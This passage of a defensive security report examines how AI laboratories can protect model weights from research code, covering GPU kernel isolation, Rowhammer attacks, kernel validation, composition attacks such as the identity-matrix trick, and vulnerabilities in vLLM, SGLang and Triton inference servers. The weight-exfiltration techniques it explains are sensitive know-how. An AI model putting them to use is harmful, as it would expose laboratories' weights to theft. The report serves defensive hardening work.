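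GPUs exchange heavy traffic throughout training, and no software patch removes the overhead of encrypting it. Encryption reduced the speed of the direct links between GPUs by about 10–18%. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) also identified transfers between GPUs as the bottleneck. That study emulated the encryption in software, and its single-GPU training times for two language models differed by an average of 1.3% from those on a real confidential H100.

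Training across many hosts would probably have an overhead of more than 10–13%, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure it. Confidential mode on their system blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data has to go from a GPU to its host, across the network to another host, and then to that host's GPU. Both transfers between a host and its GPU use the slow encrypted path.

For a rough estimate, suppose the example model's run uses 128 copies of the model, each spread over 64 GPUs. After each step, the copies average their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. With 2-byte gradients and a common averaging method, every GPU sends about 62 GB. That takes 1.25 seconds over a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, but 6.2 seconds over the encrypted path, which carries 10 GB per second. If none of that time overlapped with calculation, the 20-second step would take about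 five seconds longer.

Even an overhead of 10–13% would add 1.8 to 2.3 million GPU-hours to the 90-day run. TDISP, a new hardware standard, could restore direct transfers by bringing the network card inside the protected area, but it requires hardware and drivers that the tested system did not have.

Confidential computing also makes some research harder for reasons other than speed. It turns off detailed profiling of GPU kernels and precise GPU timers because both could leak protected data. A researcher trying to speed up a new kernel would therefore want to develop it on an ordinary machine with unprotected weights.

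### A wall around the job and a wall inside it

A virtual machine isolates the whole training job from the host. In Microsoft's test, this isolation accounted for the 2% overhead, but the program's Python libraries remained in the same virtual machine as the weights. Confidential computing also leaves the libraries with the weights, and it prevents the host from searching the virtual machine's memory for signs of theft.

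Virtual machines add little overhead to training because the host does very little once the job is running. The GPUs and network cards exchange data directly, without host software inspecting it. A weight boundary separates parts of the same job, and the weight process has to check every request from the research code. The boundary's overhead depends on how often that code has to wait for a reply, so it could be lower or higher than 2%.

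A laboratory can still use the results to decide where to run each part. An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the code inside it, so untrusted research code belongs inside one. This is especially useful for training a new design from scratch on many hosts, which needs RDMA and could run in virtual machines at close to full speed. The weight process needs protection from the host, which only a confidential virtual machine provides, with higher overhead.

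## Whether a researcher's GPU kernel can read the weights

A GPU kernel that runs inside the weight process can read every weight in that process's GPU memory, regardless of which data the researcher was supposed to give it. A kernel started by another process normally can't read those weights, although several GPU features and attacks weaken the separation between processes.

This is mainly a problem for internals code. Someone who invents a faster optimizer usually writes a new kernel for it, and the kernel has to run where the weights are.

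### What a kernel can reach

Each process that uses CUDA normally has its own context on the GPU, which is roughly the GPU's version of a process. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains how contexts keep their memory apart. Each context has its own set of addresses, which page tables in GPU memory translate into physical locations. When a kernel reads an address, the GPU looks it up in the context's tables and fetches the data, or reports an error if the tables have no entry for it. The driver writes the tables, and ordinary kernels can't change them.

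The lookup checks only whether an address belongs to the context. It doesn't distinguish between tensors, the arrays of numbers that PyTorch passes from one operation to the next. The weight process's inputs, results and weights share one context, so any kernel running there can read all of them.

Suppose a researcher writes a kernel to rescale the numbers that represent one token in the example model. The weight process gives the kernel the address and length of a tensor with 16,384 numbers, or 32 KB. Nothing on the GPU enforces the length, so a kernel that reads past the end of the tensor gets whatever is stored next. PyTorch requests GPU memory in large blocks and puts many tensors in each, so the next item could well be a weight matrix. The page tables are too coarse to prevent this, because the driver normally maps memory in 2 MB pages, and one page has room for 64 tensors of this size.

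A malicious kernel can also calculate addresses anywhere else in the context and copy the data there into its output tensor. At an assumed memory speed of 2 TB per second, copying one of the example model's square weight matrices (537 MB) takes about half a millisecond.

A CPU sandbox doesn't prevent a GPU kernel from reading the weights. Even if the researcher's Python runs in a microVM on a separate machine with no GPU, the weight process still receives the kernel and runs it with the weight process's page tables. On some recent systems, GPU kernels can also read the process's ordinary host memory. The weight process should turn that feature off, or a kernel could read any decryption keys stored there.

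### Kernels from another process

If the research code has its own process and context, its page tables contain no entries for the weight process's memory. However, some ways of sharing a GPU don't use separate contexts. The table draws on a comparison in *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024).

| Way of sharing a GPU | Can a kernel read another program's memory? | What an illegal access can stop | Main drawback |
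|---|---|---|---|
| One context for all programs | Yes | Every program | No memory protection |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | No | Every program | Suits only programs that trust one another |
| Time-sharing | No | The program at fault | Only one program runs at a time |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | No | The program's own partition | Fixed sizes, high-end GPUs only |

Research systems that try to keep GPUs busy often use the first arrangement because it lets kernels from different programs run at the same time. A team that adopts such a system to save money could unknowingly put its research kernels in the same context as the weights. Pavlidakis and colleagues found that one program's illegal access stopped MPS and every other program using it.

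MIG, a feature of Nvidia's server GPUs, divides the hardware into partitions with their own memory and processors. It provides the strongest separation of the four and works well for several small jobs that don't need the weights. Changing the partitions requires a reset. MIG can't separate a kernel from weights that the kernel has to use, since both must be in the same partition.

Processes can also share memory deliberately. CUDA lets a process create a handle for a buffer, and another process that receives the handle can map the buffer into its own context. PyTorch uses these handles to pass tensors between processes without copying them. CUDA may share the entire block of memory that contains the buffer, so a handle for a harmless tensor could expose weights stored beside it. The process that holds the weights should copy results into a separate block before sharing them, or avoid using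 handles.

A kernel may also be able to read data that an earlier kernel left behind. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs didn't clear a small, fast memory between kernels, so one program could read what another had left there. Trail of Bits used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. It didn't find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs. Matrix multiplication kernels keep pieces of the weights in this type of memory, so a similar flaw on a server GPU could leak the weights a little at a time. Clearing the memory after each kernel prevents this.

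### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer lets an attacker change the page tables without the driver's permission. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Repeatedly opening one row can drain charge from the row beside it and flip some of its bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU, where the flipped bits reduced a model's accuracy.

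GPUBreach used such flips to read memory. The attacker first fills GPU memory in a pattern that makes the driver put one of the attacker's own page tables in a row with a known weak bit. Flipping that bit changes a table entry so that one of the attacker's addresses leads to another page table. The attacker's kernel can then edit its own page tables and reach all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues extracted a language model's weights this way. They also took control of the host, even with the IOMMU on.

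That attack assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that the GPU uses to detect and repair errors. Nvidia had advised owners worried about Rowhammer to turn it on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that turning on ECC is not enough. Earlier attacks on the A6000 had flipped 16 to 758 bits per gigabyte. GPUThor hammered the important rows much harder and flipped about 114,000 on the same model of GPU with ECC off.

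With so many flips, some fall close together. The GPU's ECC can correct one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three can cause it to correct the data wrongly and continue. The researchers took four days to find usable errors on an A6000 with ECC on. The attack then gained control of memory in less than two minutes, and one triple error gave them root access on the host with the IOMMU on.

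GPUThor caused no flips on the GPUs it tested that had HBM, the stacked memory in the servers that train large models. Weights on those servers are not known to be at risk from Rowhammer, although an Nvidia notice lists recent server GPUs as possibly affected. The more immediate danger is a cheaper GPU that runs a grader or data filter on a host that also holds weights or keys. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, told its sites to prioritize multi-user machines with the vulnerable type of memory and to check that ECC and the IOMMU were on. Both settings make the attack harder, but a separate machine is again the better defense.

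### Adding limits to each memory access

Software can impose limits that the GPU lacks. Guardian gives each program a continuous partition of GPU memory and rewrites its kernels so that they can't leave it. It works on PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's compiler normally includes in programs and libraries, even closed-source ones. Before every read or write, Guardian inserts two instructions that calculate:

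safe address = (address AND mask) OR base

Each partition's size must be a power of two. For a 16 MB partition, the mask keeps the last 24 bits of the address, which give the position inside the partition. The base supplies the remaining bits. This turns an address outside the partition into one inside it, so a kernel that tries to read another partition's data reads data from its own partition instead.

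The two instructions take about eight clock cycles, while a read from the GPU's main memory takes 220–350. In tests with PyTorch and Caffe, Guardian increased running times by 9% on average. Part of that came from sending CUDA calls through a separate process. In one group of tests, the memory limits alone added 2.9%. A version that used ordinary "if" checks, which can report an illegal access, took about 1.7 times as long as unprotected code. All the tests ran on GPUs with 16 GB of memory or less. Large language models use heavily tuned kernels that often reuse data in fast caches, where eight extra cycles matter more.

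Guardian doesn't separate one program's buffers from one another, so simply installing it in the weight process wouldn't protect the weights. The weight process could instead give each research kernel a partition that contains only the tensors the kernel needs, but it would have to copy them there first. One square weight matrix of the example model, with its inputs and outputs, would need a partition of about 1 GB.

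This method can handle hand-written CUDA and Triton, a Python-like language that researchers use for many new kernels, because both compile to PTX on Nvidia GPUs. The weight process would have to reject kernels submitted as machine code. Guardian supports only the instructions in CUDA 11.7. Newer GPUs have instructions that copy whole blocks of memory, and limiting the starting address doesn't limit where such a copy ends.

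### Checking a kernel before it runs

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) moves most of the checking to load time. Its validator reads a kernel's machine code, works out a formula for every address the kernel can access, and tries to prove that each address stays within a permitted region.

In the paper's example, a kernel fills an array using 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number. The address is:

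base + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number)

Both numbers start at zero, so the largest block number is 127 and the largest thread number is 255. The last write therefore starts 131,068 bytes after the base. If the base is far enough from the end of the permitted region, the kernel can't write past that end. The validator accepts the kernel on that condition, and a trusted component checks the condition each time the kernel starts.

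Honeycomb also divides a program's GPU addresses into regions with different access rules, including one that the program's own kernels can't access. A weight process could keep its weights in that region and let research kernels use the others within the same context. Guardian doesn't offer this separation.

The overhead for language models was small. Running BERT, a model with 110 million weights, took 2% longer, and training a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 took no longer. Validating all of the GPT-2 program's kernels was a one-time step that took 162 milliseconds. Across all 23 test programs, the change in running time ranged from an 11% reduction to a 27% increase. Much of the 27% increase came from a simpler driver that copied large images slowly.

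The validator has trouble when a kernel reads a number from memory and uses it to choose the next address. A language model does this in its first step, when it uses each token number to select a row from a table. For such cases, the developer has to add a check that runs on the GPU. The GPT-2 program needed 44 of these checks, mostly because of its sorting kernels, while BERT needed none. GPT-2 also needed 1,529 conditions on the values passed to its kernels, though a script could write these.

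Honeycomb examines machine code, so it doesn't matter whether a kernel was written in Triton or CUDA. Matrix multiplications and element-by-element operations usually pass validation unchanged. Researchers may have to rewrite more unusual kernels when the compiler rearranges the code in a way the validator can't analyze. Mai and colleagues found that making PyTorch load the validated kernels was a bigger practical problem than validating them.

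The prototype works on only one AMD GPU. A version for Nvidia's GPUs would have to either interpret machine code that Nvidia doesn't fully document, or check the PTX and trust Nvidia's compiler to translate it correctly. The validator's code, about 12,000 lines, would also become part of the trusted code base.

Newer work mostly tries to protect individual buffers. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues) combines a tag in each memory address with limits stored beside the buffer, and it runs on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table with the start and size of every buffer, but its design includes hardware changes. The rescaling example needs this kind of protection, which would stop the kernel at the end of its 32 KB tensor. However, both projects deal with memory errors, and a tool that catches accidents may not stop a kernel author who deliberately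 forges a tag or changes the stored limits. A laboratory would need to test such a tool against hostile kernels before relying on it.

*ShadowScope* (2025) describes another approach, which compares a running kernel's behavior with a record of trusted runs. This suits a serving system that runs the same kernels for months, but a new research kernel has no trusted runs to compare it with.

### Restricted languages, reviewed libraries and signatures

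A Triton program can add any number to a memory address and read from the result. Triton looks safer than CUDA because the researcher works with blocks of data and the compiler manages the threads, but neither feature prevents such reads. Masks make the program skip positions beyond the end of a tensor, but they are optional, and the researcher writes them.

A safer language would let a kernel refer only to the tensors it received, by name and position, and its compiler would keep every position within the tensor's bounds. WebGPU, which lets web pages run code on a visitor's GPU, works roughly like this. Researchers would have to port their kernels to the new language and would lose some of the low-level control that makes hand-written CUDA fast. The compiler would also become trusted code.

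A simpler option is for the weight process to provide a fixed library of reviewed operations, such as matrix multiplication and the standard optimizers, for researchers to choose from. This is enough for most results-only code and for many changes to a model's size or layout, but researchers can't run a new Triton or CUDA kernel until someone has reviewed it.

Signing ensures that only approved kernels run. The SL5 draft's signing rule requires the GPU itself to check the compiled form of each operation, because an attacker who controls the host could skip a check in the host's software. *SAGE* shows that software can verify code on an Nvidia A100 GPU without special security hardware, which could help on GPUs that lack such hardware.

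Triton is hard to combine with signing. It compiles kernels while the program runs, often producing several versions for different types and sizes of data, and may then time dozens of variants to find the fastest. Under a signing rule, researchers would have to produce and submit every variant in advance. A tool like Honeycomb could make this tolerable by automatically signing the kernels it can prove safe, so that people review only the rest. Without such a tool, signing would block unsafe kernels only if reviewers caught them.

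### When approved operations leak together

Even if each operation is safe on its own, an attacker may be able to combine them to leak the weights. The SL5 draft calls this a composition attack. Thiergart and colleagues are concerned with a compromised host, because the host decides which operations the GPU runs and in what order.

Matrix multiplication is a simple example. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a weight matrix and passes the result to the next layer. Suppose the attacker replaces the input with the identity matrix. Multiplying a matrix by the identity leaves it unchanged, so the result is an exact copy of the weights. A second approved operation, which normally sends the model's answers to the host, can then send the copy out. Both operations work as intended and neither reads outside its tensors, so Guardian and Honeycomb would accept them.

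The first of the draft's two possible solutions is to allow only fused kernels, which combine many operations into one, after verifying that they can't leak weights alone or together. Intermediate results then stay inside the kernel, where the host can't redirect them. Fusing a single layer isn't enough to prevent the identity-matrix trick, because an attacker can still choose the numbers that go into the kernel and get detailed results back. A kernel that accepts only tokens and returns only a chosen token is much safer, but it would be very difficult to build for a model spread over many GPUs. This approach needs no help from the GPU's manufacturer, though the draft warns that it may make the laboratory's own software more complicated.

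The other solution is to have the GPU check the order of operations. The draft's example is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI chips that excludes the host's CPU from the trusted code base and has the chip control access to its own memory. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, also verifies the sequence of tasks. If the host adds, omits or reorders operations, the sequence no longer matches the approved one. In the identity-matrix example, the approved sequence would send the layer's result to the next layer and never to the host. The check also has to cover where each operation gets its data, because the attacker could otherwise keep the order and change only the addresses.

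A fixed sequence suits a finished model that answers questions, because the model repeats nearly the same operations for every token. Research changes the sequence constantly. Adding a normalization step to each layer, for example, creates a new sequence that a person or a program has to approve before it runs, even if the laboratory has already approved every kernel in it. Sequence checks also need support from the chip manufacturer, and the draft says that current commercial AI chips have no way to prevent composition attacks.

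### Kernels that have to read the weights

Many research kernels have a legitimate reason to read the weights. A new optimizer reads the weights and gradients and writes updated weights. An interpretability kernel might look for patterns in a weight matrix and return a summary. Memory checks can confine such a kernel to the tensors it is allowed to use, but it can still copy the weights from its permitted input to its permitted output.

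The size of the output that leaves the weight process then matters more than what the kernel can read. Suppose a kernel on each of the example model's 8,192 GPUs returns a 32 KB summary after every 20-second step. Together, these summaries could carry out 2 TB, the size of the model, in about 41 hours. If the whole run instead returned one 4-byte number per step, sending 2 TB would take more than 300,000 years.

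An optimizer can work under a strict limit because its main output, the new weights, can stay in the weight process. The researcher needs only a few numbers, such as the error after each step. Interpretability research often needs far more detail, and a useful summary may be large enough to have pieces of the weights hidden in it. For that work, the laboratory has to review what the kernel computes as well as where it reads, or trust the kernel and its author with the weights.

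## Splitting an inference server into separate processes

A researcher who needs only a model's answers doesn't need to run code next to the weights, because an inference server can hold the model, take in prompts and return text. Three widely used servers, vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's Triton Inference Server (unrelated to the Triton language for GPU kernels), already divide this work between processes. When vLLM runs on several GPUs, the process that reads requests from the network doesn't load the weights. But the developers divided these servers mainly for speed and flexibility, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to get from one process into another.

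### How a request passes through vLLM

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main types of process: API servers, engine cores and GPU workers. Suppose an evaluation script sends vLLM an exam question. The API server receives the question and converts its text into token numbers. If the question includes an image, the API server loads that too. It then sends the tokens to the engine core with sampling settings, such as the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. According to *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, these messages travel through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, in msgpack, a compact format for plain data.

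At each step, the engine core's scheduler selects which waiting requests the GPUs will process and how many tokens of each, perhaps 1,000 for a new question and one for a half-written answer. The engine core also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed so that the GPUs don't have to recalculate them. The cache occupies blocks of GPU memory, and a table records which blocks belong to which request.

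Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads that GPU's share of the weights. The engine core puts its instructions for each step in a queue in shared memory, and every worker reads them. For a new request, the instructions include the token numbers, the sampling settings and the memory table. The workers keep a copy, so vLLM sends only the changes at later steps. After the workers have run the model and chosen a token, its number goes back through the engine core to the API server, which converts it into text for the script.

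A server with four GPUs normally has six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. By that count, the example model on two eight-GPU machines would need 18, and only the 16 workers would hold weights. The messages are tiny compared with the weights, since a 1,000-token question takes 4 KB and each worker holds 125 GB.

The layout can vary, however. *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture* shows a simpler setup in which the scheduler and the code that runs the model share one process. An operator who relies on the split should check which processes load the weights.

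### How SGLang and Triton divide the work

SGLang's main process receives requests and converts text into tokens. *Life of a Request in SGLang* quotes the source code, which describes two other processes, a scheduler that groups requests and runs them through the model, and a "detokenizer" that converts the answers back into text. The scheduling code therefore shares a process with the weights. Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating inference servers, can take over the text conversion. According to Nvidia's reference guide, it does this by default in a front end written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and passes only token numbers to SGLang.

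Triton accepts models from many frameworks and has a separate component, called a backend, for each. In its Python backend, a C++ part receives requests, and a "stub" process loads and runs the model's Python code. The two exchange data through shared memory.

| Server | Receives requests | Holds the weights | Other code beside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on several GPUs | API server | One worker per GPU | Python model code and plug-ins |
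| SGLang | Main process | Scheduler process | Scheduling and Python model code |
| Triton with the Python backend | Main server | Stub process | Whatever Python the model's author supplied |

Triton runs a model author's Python outside the main server process but in the same process as the model. This limits the damage from a crash, but it gives the least predictable code access to the decrypted weights.

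### What the split does to speed

vLLM originally ran its API server and engine in one process. Python normally lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time, so formatting one user's answer could delay the next GPU step for everyone. When vLLM's developers profiled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one H100 GPU, the API server took 33% of the running time and scheduling took 29%. The GPU was running the model for only 38%.

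Version 0.6.0 of vLLM moved the API server into its own process. Together with other changes, this raised throughput 2.7-fold for that model and 1.8-fold for a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. The developers gave no separate figure for the split, and some of the other changes had large effects. Scheduling several steps at once added 28% for the larger model. The later redesign that gave vLLM its current layout raised throughput by up to another 1.7 times, again through many savings in CPU work. A server can therefore get faster while its developers split it into processes, but these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the split.

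Separate processes still compete for CPU cores if they share a machine. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent version of vLLM on four and eight GPUs. The first token of an answer arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times faster with plenty of CPU cores than with only one more core than there were GPUs. In long conversations, converting text into tokens could take about 80% of the wait, because the server converts the whole conversation again at every turn while the GPUs reuse their cached results. Moving the API server to another machine would free the cores that drive the GPUs from this work, which could improve both speed and security.

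The channel between the scheduler and the workers is harder to move, because every step depends on it. The engine core can't write new instructions until every worker has read the previous ones. Chung and colleagues found that under heavy load, CPU work usually took well under a tenth of a second per step, but the slowest 1% of delays added up to 0.54–1.70 seconds, mostly in workers waiting to read their instructions. Adding cores roughly halved these delays. SGLang and Nvidia's inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, use the same pattern.

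The boundary should run in front of the scheduler because it adds less delay there. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. A boundary that adds half a millisecond in each direction would delay the whole answer by about a millisecond if it ran between the API server and the engine core, because the GPUs don't wait for the API server before starting the next token. Between the scheduler and the workers, it could add a millisecond to every step, or half a second in total. The drawback of putting the boundary in front of the scheduler is that the scheduler becomes part of the trusted code base.

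### Why separate processes don't yet protect the weights

A typical installation runs all of vLLM's processes under one user account. On Linux, a program can often read the memory of other programs under the same account, depending on the system's settings. vLLM's security guide warns that a program may also be able to read the others' environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

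The processes can share files too. vLLM keeps compiled code and other data in a cache directory and loads them without checking whether someone has changed them. An attacker who took over the API server could plant a file there, and a worker might run it the next time it started.

The API server is the process most likely to be compromised first. PointGuard AI's *vLLM Serving Framework Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution* describes a flaw, published in February 2026, that let a specially made media file run an attacker's code on the host (CVE-2026-22778). The API server loads media, so it is the process such an attacker would control. A real boundary between it and the weights would limit the attacker to querying the model, whereas if the processes share an account, the attacker may be able to reach the weights directly.

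Connections between machines are also open by default. PyTorch's communication library, which vLLM uses even on a single host, does not encrypt messages or check who is connecting. PyTorch's developers chose this for performance and expect the operator to isolate the network. vLLM can require an API key for questions to the model, but the key doesn't protect every command, so anyone who can reach the server may still be able to pause it or replace the model's weights. A developer mode adds a command that can call any method on the engine, which the guide describes as "extremely dangerous".

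### ShadowMQ and the trouble with pickle

Python programs often exchange data in a format called pickle, which can store almost any Python object. A pickled message can also contain instructions that run as the receiver unpacks it, so accepting one from an attacker amounts to running the attacker's code. (Model files in this format carry the same danger.)

In 2024, Oligo Security discovered that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled messages from ZeroMQ connections that didn't check the sender. Over the next year, it found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied the code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it came from vLLM. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) covered the full findings in November 2025. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed to the public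 internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers.

Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a plain-text data format, and Modular switched to msgpack. Nvidia added a check that each message comes from a sender with a secret key. This blocks senders without the key, but it is a weaker defense for a boundary around model weights. If the messages are still pickled, an attacker who takes over a process with the key can use it to run code on the other side of the boundary.

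When vLLM's old engine ran across several machines, the secondary machines unpacked pickled messages from the primary one, so an attacker who controlled the primary could spread to the machines that held the rest of the model. According to OSV's entry on the flaw, vLLM's developers decided not to repair the old engine, which was already off by default, because the change would have been too invasive. Oligo less precisely described the flaw as fixed because a new engine had become the default. vLLM (2025) removed the last of the old engine in version 0.11.0.

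When Oligo published its report, Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the same problem in a newer part of SGLang, a backup system that accepted pickled messages over the network without checking the sender. Fixing one connection at a time hasn't been enough. A weight process should contain no code that unpacks pickled messages, so that a new feature can't reintroduce the problem by accident.

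### How Triton exposed its private memory

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published in August 2025, describes an attack that began with an oversized request. The request could make the Python backend fail, and Triton then returned an error message that included the full name of the backend's private shared memory.

Triton also lets users pass inputs and outputs through their own shared memory, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. When a user named a shared memory region, Triton did not check whether it belonged to the user or the backend. An attacker without an account could therefore read and change the backend's private memory through ordinary requests. That memory held control records and memory addresses that the backend trusted, so changing them could let the attacker take over the server and steal its models.

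Nvidia released a fix in version 25.07, less than three months after Wiz reported the problem. The next version fixed another flaw involving the same memory, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329*. Shared memory is fast because neither side has to copy data through the operating system, but the receiving side has to treat everything in it as untrusted. Access to the memory also needs a permission check, even if its name is hidden.

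### SGLang's commands for sending out weights

CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported a 2026 flaw in SGLang that let a remote attacker copy all of a model's weights (CVE-2026-15978). The attacker could use two commands to start a broadcast of the weights between GPUs and then transfer the data. Any server without API keys was vulnerable if an attacker could reach it over the network.

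The attacker didn't need to corrupt memory or run any code, because sending weights was one of the server's features. Splitting SGLang into more processes would not have helped as long as the process holding the weights still executed the command.

Setting an API key closes this route, but CERT/CC listed a related flaw in which SGLang could reveal its API keys if the operator had set only an administrator's key. A more dependable fix is to remove weight-transfer commands from the interface that handles queries. Reinforcement learning still has to copy newly trained weights to inference servers, often many times in a run, but it can do this over a separate connection that only the training side's weight processes can reach.

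### A smaller process with a stricter interface

A hardened server could keep most of vLLM's layout. The API server would run on another machine or in a microVM, along with the research code that calls it. The scheduler and workers would stay together on the trusted side. A small loader would obtain the decryption key, decrypt the weights for the workers and erase the key before the server accepted its first request.

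Each request to the trusted side could be a fixed-size record. For the example model, the record might contain an 8-byte request number, four 4-byte fields for the temperature, another sampling setting, the maximum answer length and the number of tokens, and space for 8,192 tokens. That comes to about 33 KB. Short questions would leave most of the space empty, and long ones would need several records. Even so, 1,000 records per second would use only 33 MB per second. A reply could be just 16 bytes, containing the request number, one token and a status code.

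Fixed sizes determine in advance how much memory the receiver needs for a message. vLLM had to add limits for a type of input that clients can compress, because a message of a few hundred bytes could otherwise expand to hundreds of gigabytes. Plain number fields also leave little for the receiver to interpret, though it would still have to check each value's range and the sender's permission. Errors should be numeric codes without text, since Triton's error message revealed the name that the attacker needed.

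CERT/CC recommends formats such as JSON or msgpack instead of pickle. Either would be a big improvement, and msgpack would require fewer changes to vLLM. But both allow messages of varying size and structure, so the weight process would need a larger parser and stricter limits than with fixed records.

The ban on sending code affects some research. A researcher studying how models choose words may want to change candidate tokens' scores with a Python function. SGLang has an option that sends the function to the server and runs it inside the inference worker. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* explains that any client that could reach a server with the option enabled could run any Python there, and that SGLang recommended the option for serving two popular models.

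The weight process could instead offer common adjustments as settings, such as a list of forbidden tokens. For unusual methods, it could send the hundred highest token scores to the researcher's code and wait for that code to choose a token. If the exchange adds 0.2 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond step, the answer takes 1% longer. Access to these scores makes it easier to copy the model by querying it, so a laboratory may want to limit who can receive them.

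The workers also need their own user account and cache directory, and no other account should have access to the GPU's device files. By default, vLLM loads every general plug-in it finds into every worker, so the operator should allow only reviewed plug-ins.

### Two virtual machines with a shared buffer

Separate accounts still depend on one host kernel. In an online discussion of upload limits, an engineer who writes software for loading models onto AI chips outlined a stronger arrangement. The Python program that calls the model runs in one guest virtual machine, while the weights and GPU driver are in a more privileged guest or on the host. The Python side writes token numbers into a circular buffer, a block of shared memory that both sides reuse from the beginning when they reach the end. The privileged side uses the GPU driver to transfer the tokens to the GPU, and the answers return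 the same way.

The privileged guest is the better place for the driver, since GPU passthrough confines a driver flaw to that guest. The Python guest then has no route to the GPU except through the buffer. Python code there can crash or install any package without affecting the process that holds the weights. The delay should also be small because the messages stay on one machine, although the engineer gave no measurements.

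The shared buffer should contain only records like those described above, without memory addresses or control data. The privileged side also has to copy each record into private memory before checking it. Otherwise, an attacker could supply a valid token number and change it after the check but before the GPU uses it.

The two guests still share a CPU, so side channels remain possible. The engineer suggested running the privileged side on a separate CPU on the same motherboard. Another participant proposed putting a very simple device, with no operating system and only a few commands, between the inference machines and the outside world. The device would be easier to inspect than a full server, but someone would have to change it whenever researchers needed a new command.

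### Confidential inference

In both arrangements, whoever controls the physical machine can still read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that uses confidential computing to protect the weights from the host as well. An enclave, a program in protected memory, loads and runs the model. The host's programs start the enclave and pass data to it through a predefined tunnel, which is the enclave's only connection to the outside.

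The host copies the encrypted weights into the enclave. The enclave then creates a temporary public and private key pair and sends the public key to the key management system inside a signed attestation. If the attestation shows that the enclave is running the approved code, the system encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key and sends it back. The host relays this reply but can't read it, because only the enclave has the private key.

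Running the key system as a cloud provider's service is convenient, but an attacker with the laboratory's administrator account could change the system's rules and decrypt the weights elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's top two security levels as requiring the key system to run inside an enclave. RAND's report strongly recommends confidential computing at those levels, but this is not a fully independent endorsement, because the chief executive of Pattern Labs (now Irregular) co-wrote the report.

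The key system must also stop accepting an old enclave program once someone finds a flaw in it. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host could start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. A laboratory that changes its inference code every week would accumulate many versions to revoke, which is another reason to keep the code inside the enclave small and stable.

Putting all of vLLM in a confidential virtual machine would not achieve this, because the API server would also be inside, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the technology does not protect against vulnerable inference code there. The tunnel should lead directly to the trusted side's narrow interface. A process outside the trusted side should handle web requests and media files, and it should run in a separate enclave if users' data also needs protection from the host.

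Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system for serving finished models and left training and interpretability out of scope. They want a generic enclave program that can load many different models without frequent changes. This works well for new weights in a standard design, but in vLLM each model design is Python code that runs in the worker. If a researcher could send new Python along with the weights, the attestation would identify the loader but not the code it then ran. A generic loader therefore needs each new design in a form that it can check before running.

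## Sending compiled computation graphs instead of Python

A new model design normally reaches the GPUs as Python code, which can do anything that the process running it is allowed to do. A researcher could instead send a computation graph, which is a fixed list of operations and the data that flows between them, with no Python in it. The researcher's code builds the graph on a machine without weights. The process that holds the weights then checks the graph and runs a compiled version on the real weights.

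Sending compiled computation graphs instead of Python could move a good deal of internals code outside the weight boundary, including new architectures and optimizers built from standard operations. The main difficulty is that a valid graph can return the weights.

### From Python to machine code

Take a network with two layers as wide as the example model's. Its input `x` is one token's 16,384 numbers, and each layer has a square weight matrix, `w1` or `w2`. In JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, the network is one line of code: `jnp.maximum(x @ w1, 0) @ w2`. The `@` sign multiplies matrices, and `maximum` replaces negative numbers with zero.

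To build the graph, the researcher gives JAX dummy tensors. According to JAX's documentation, these can be any objects with a shape and a number format, so they need no values. JAX runs the Python once on the dummies and records every operation. It then translates the record into StableHLO, a graph format that several frameworks and compilers share. The table shows the first layer at each stage, slightly simplified.

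| Stage | The first layer |
|---|---|
| Python | `jnp.maximum(x @ w1, 0)` |
| JAX's traced form | `a = dot_general(x, w1)`, then `b = max(a, 0)` |
| StableHLO | `stablehlo.dot_general`, with `w1` listed as `tensor<16384x16384xbf16>`, then `stablehlo.maximum` |
| Compiled code | GPU kernels, one of which may do both operations together |

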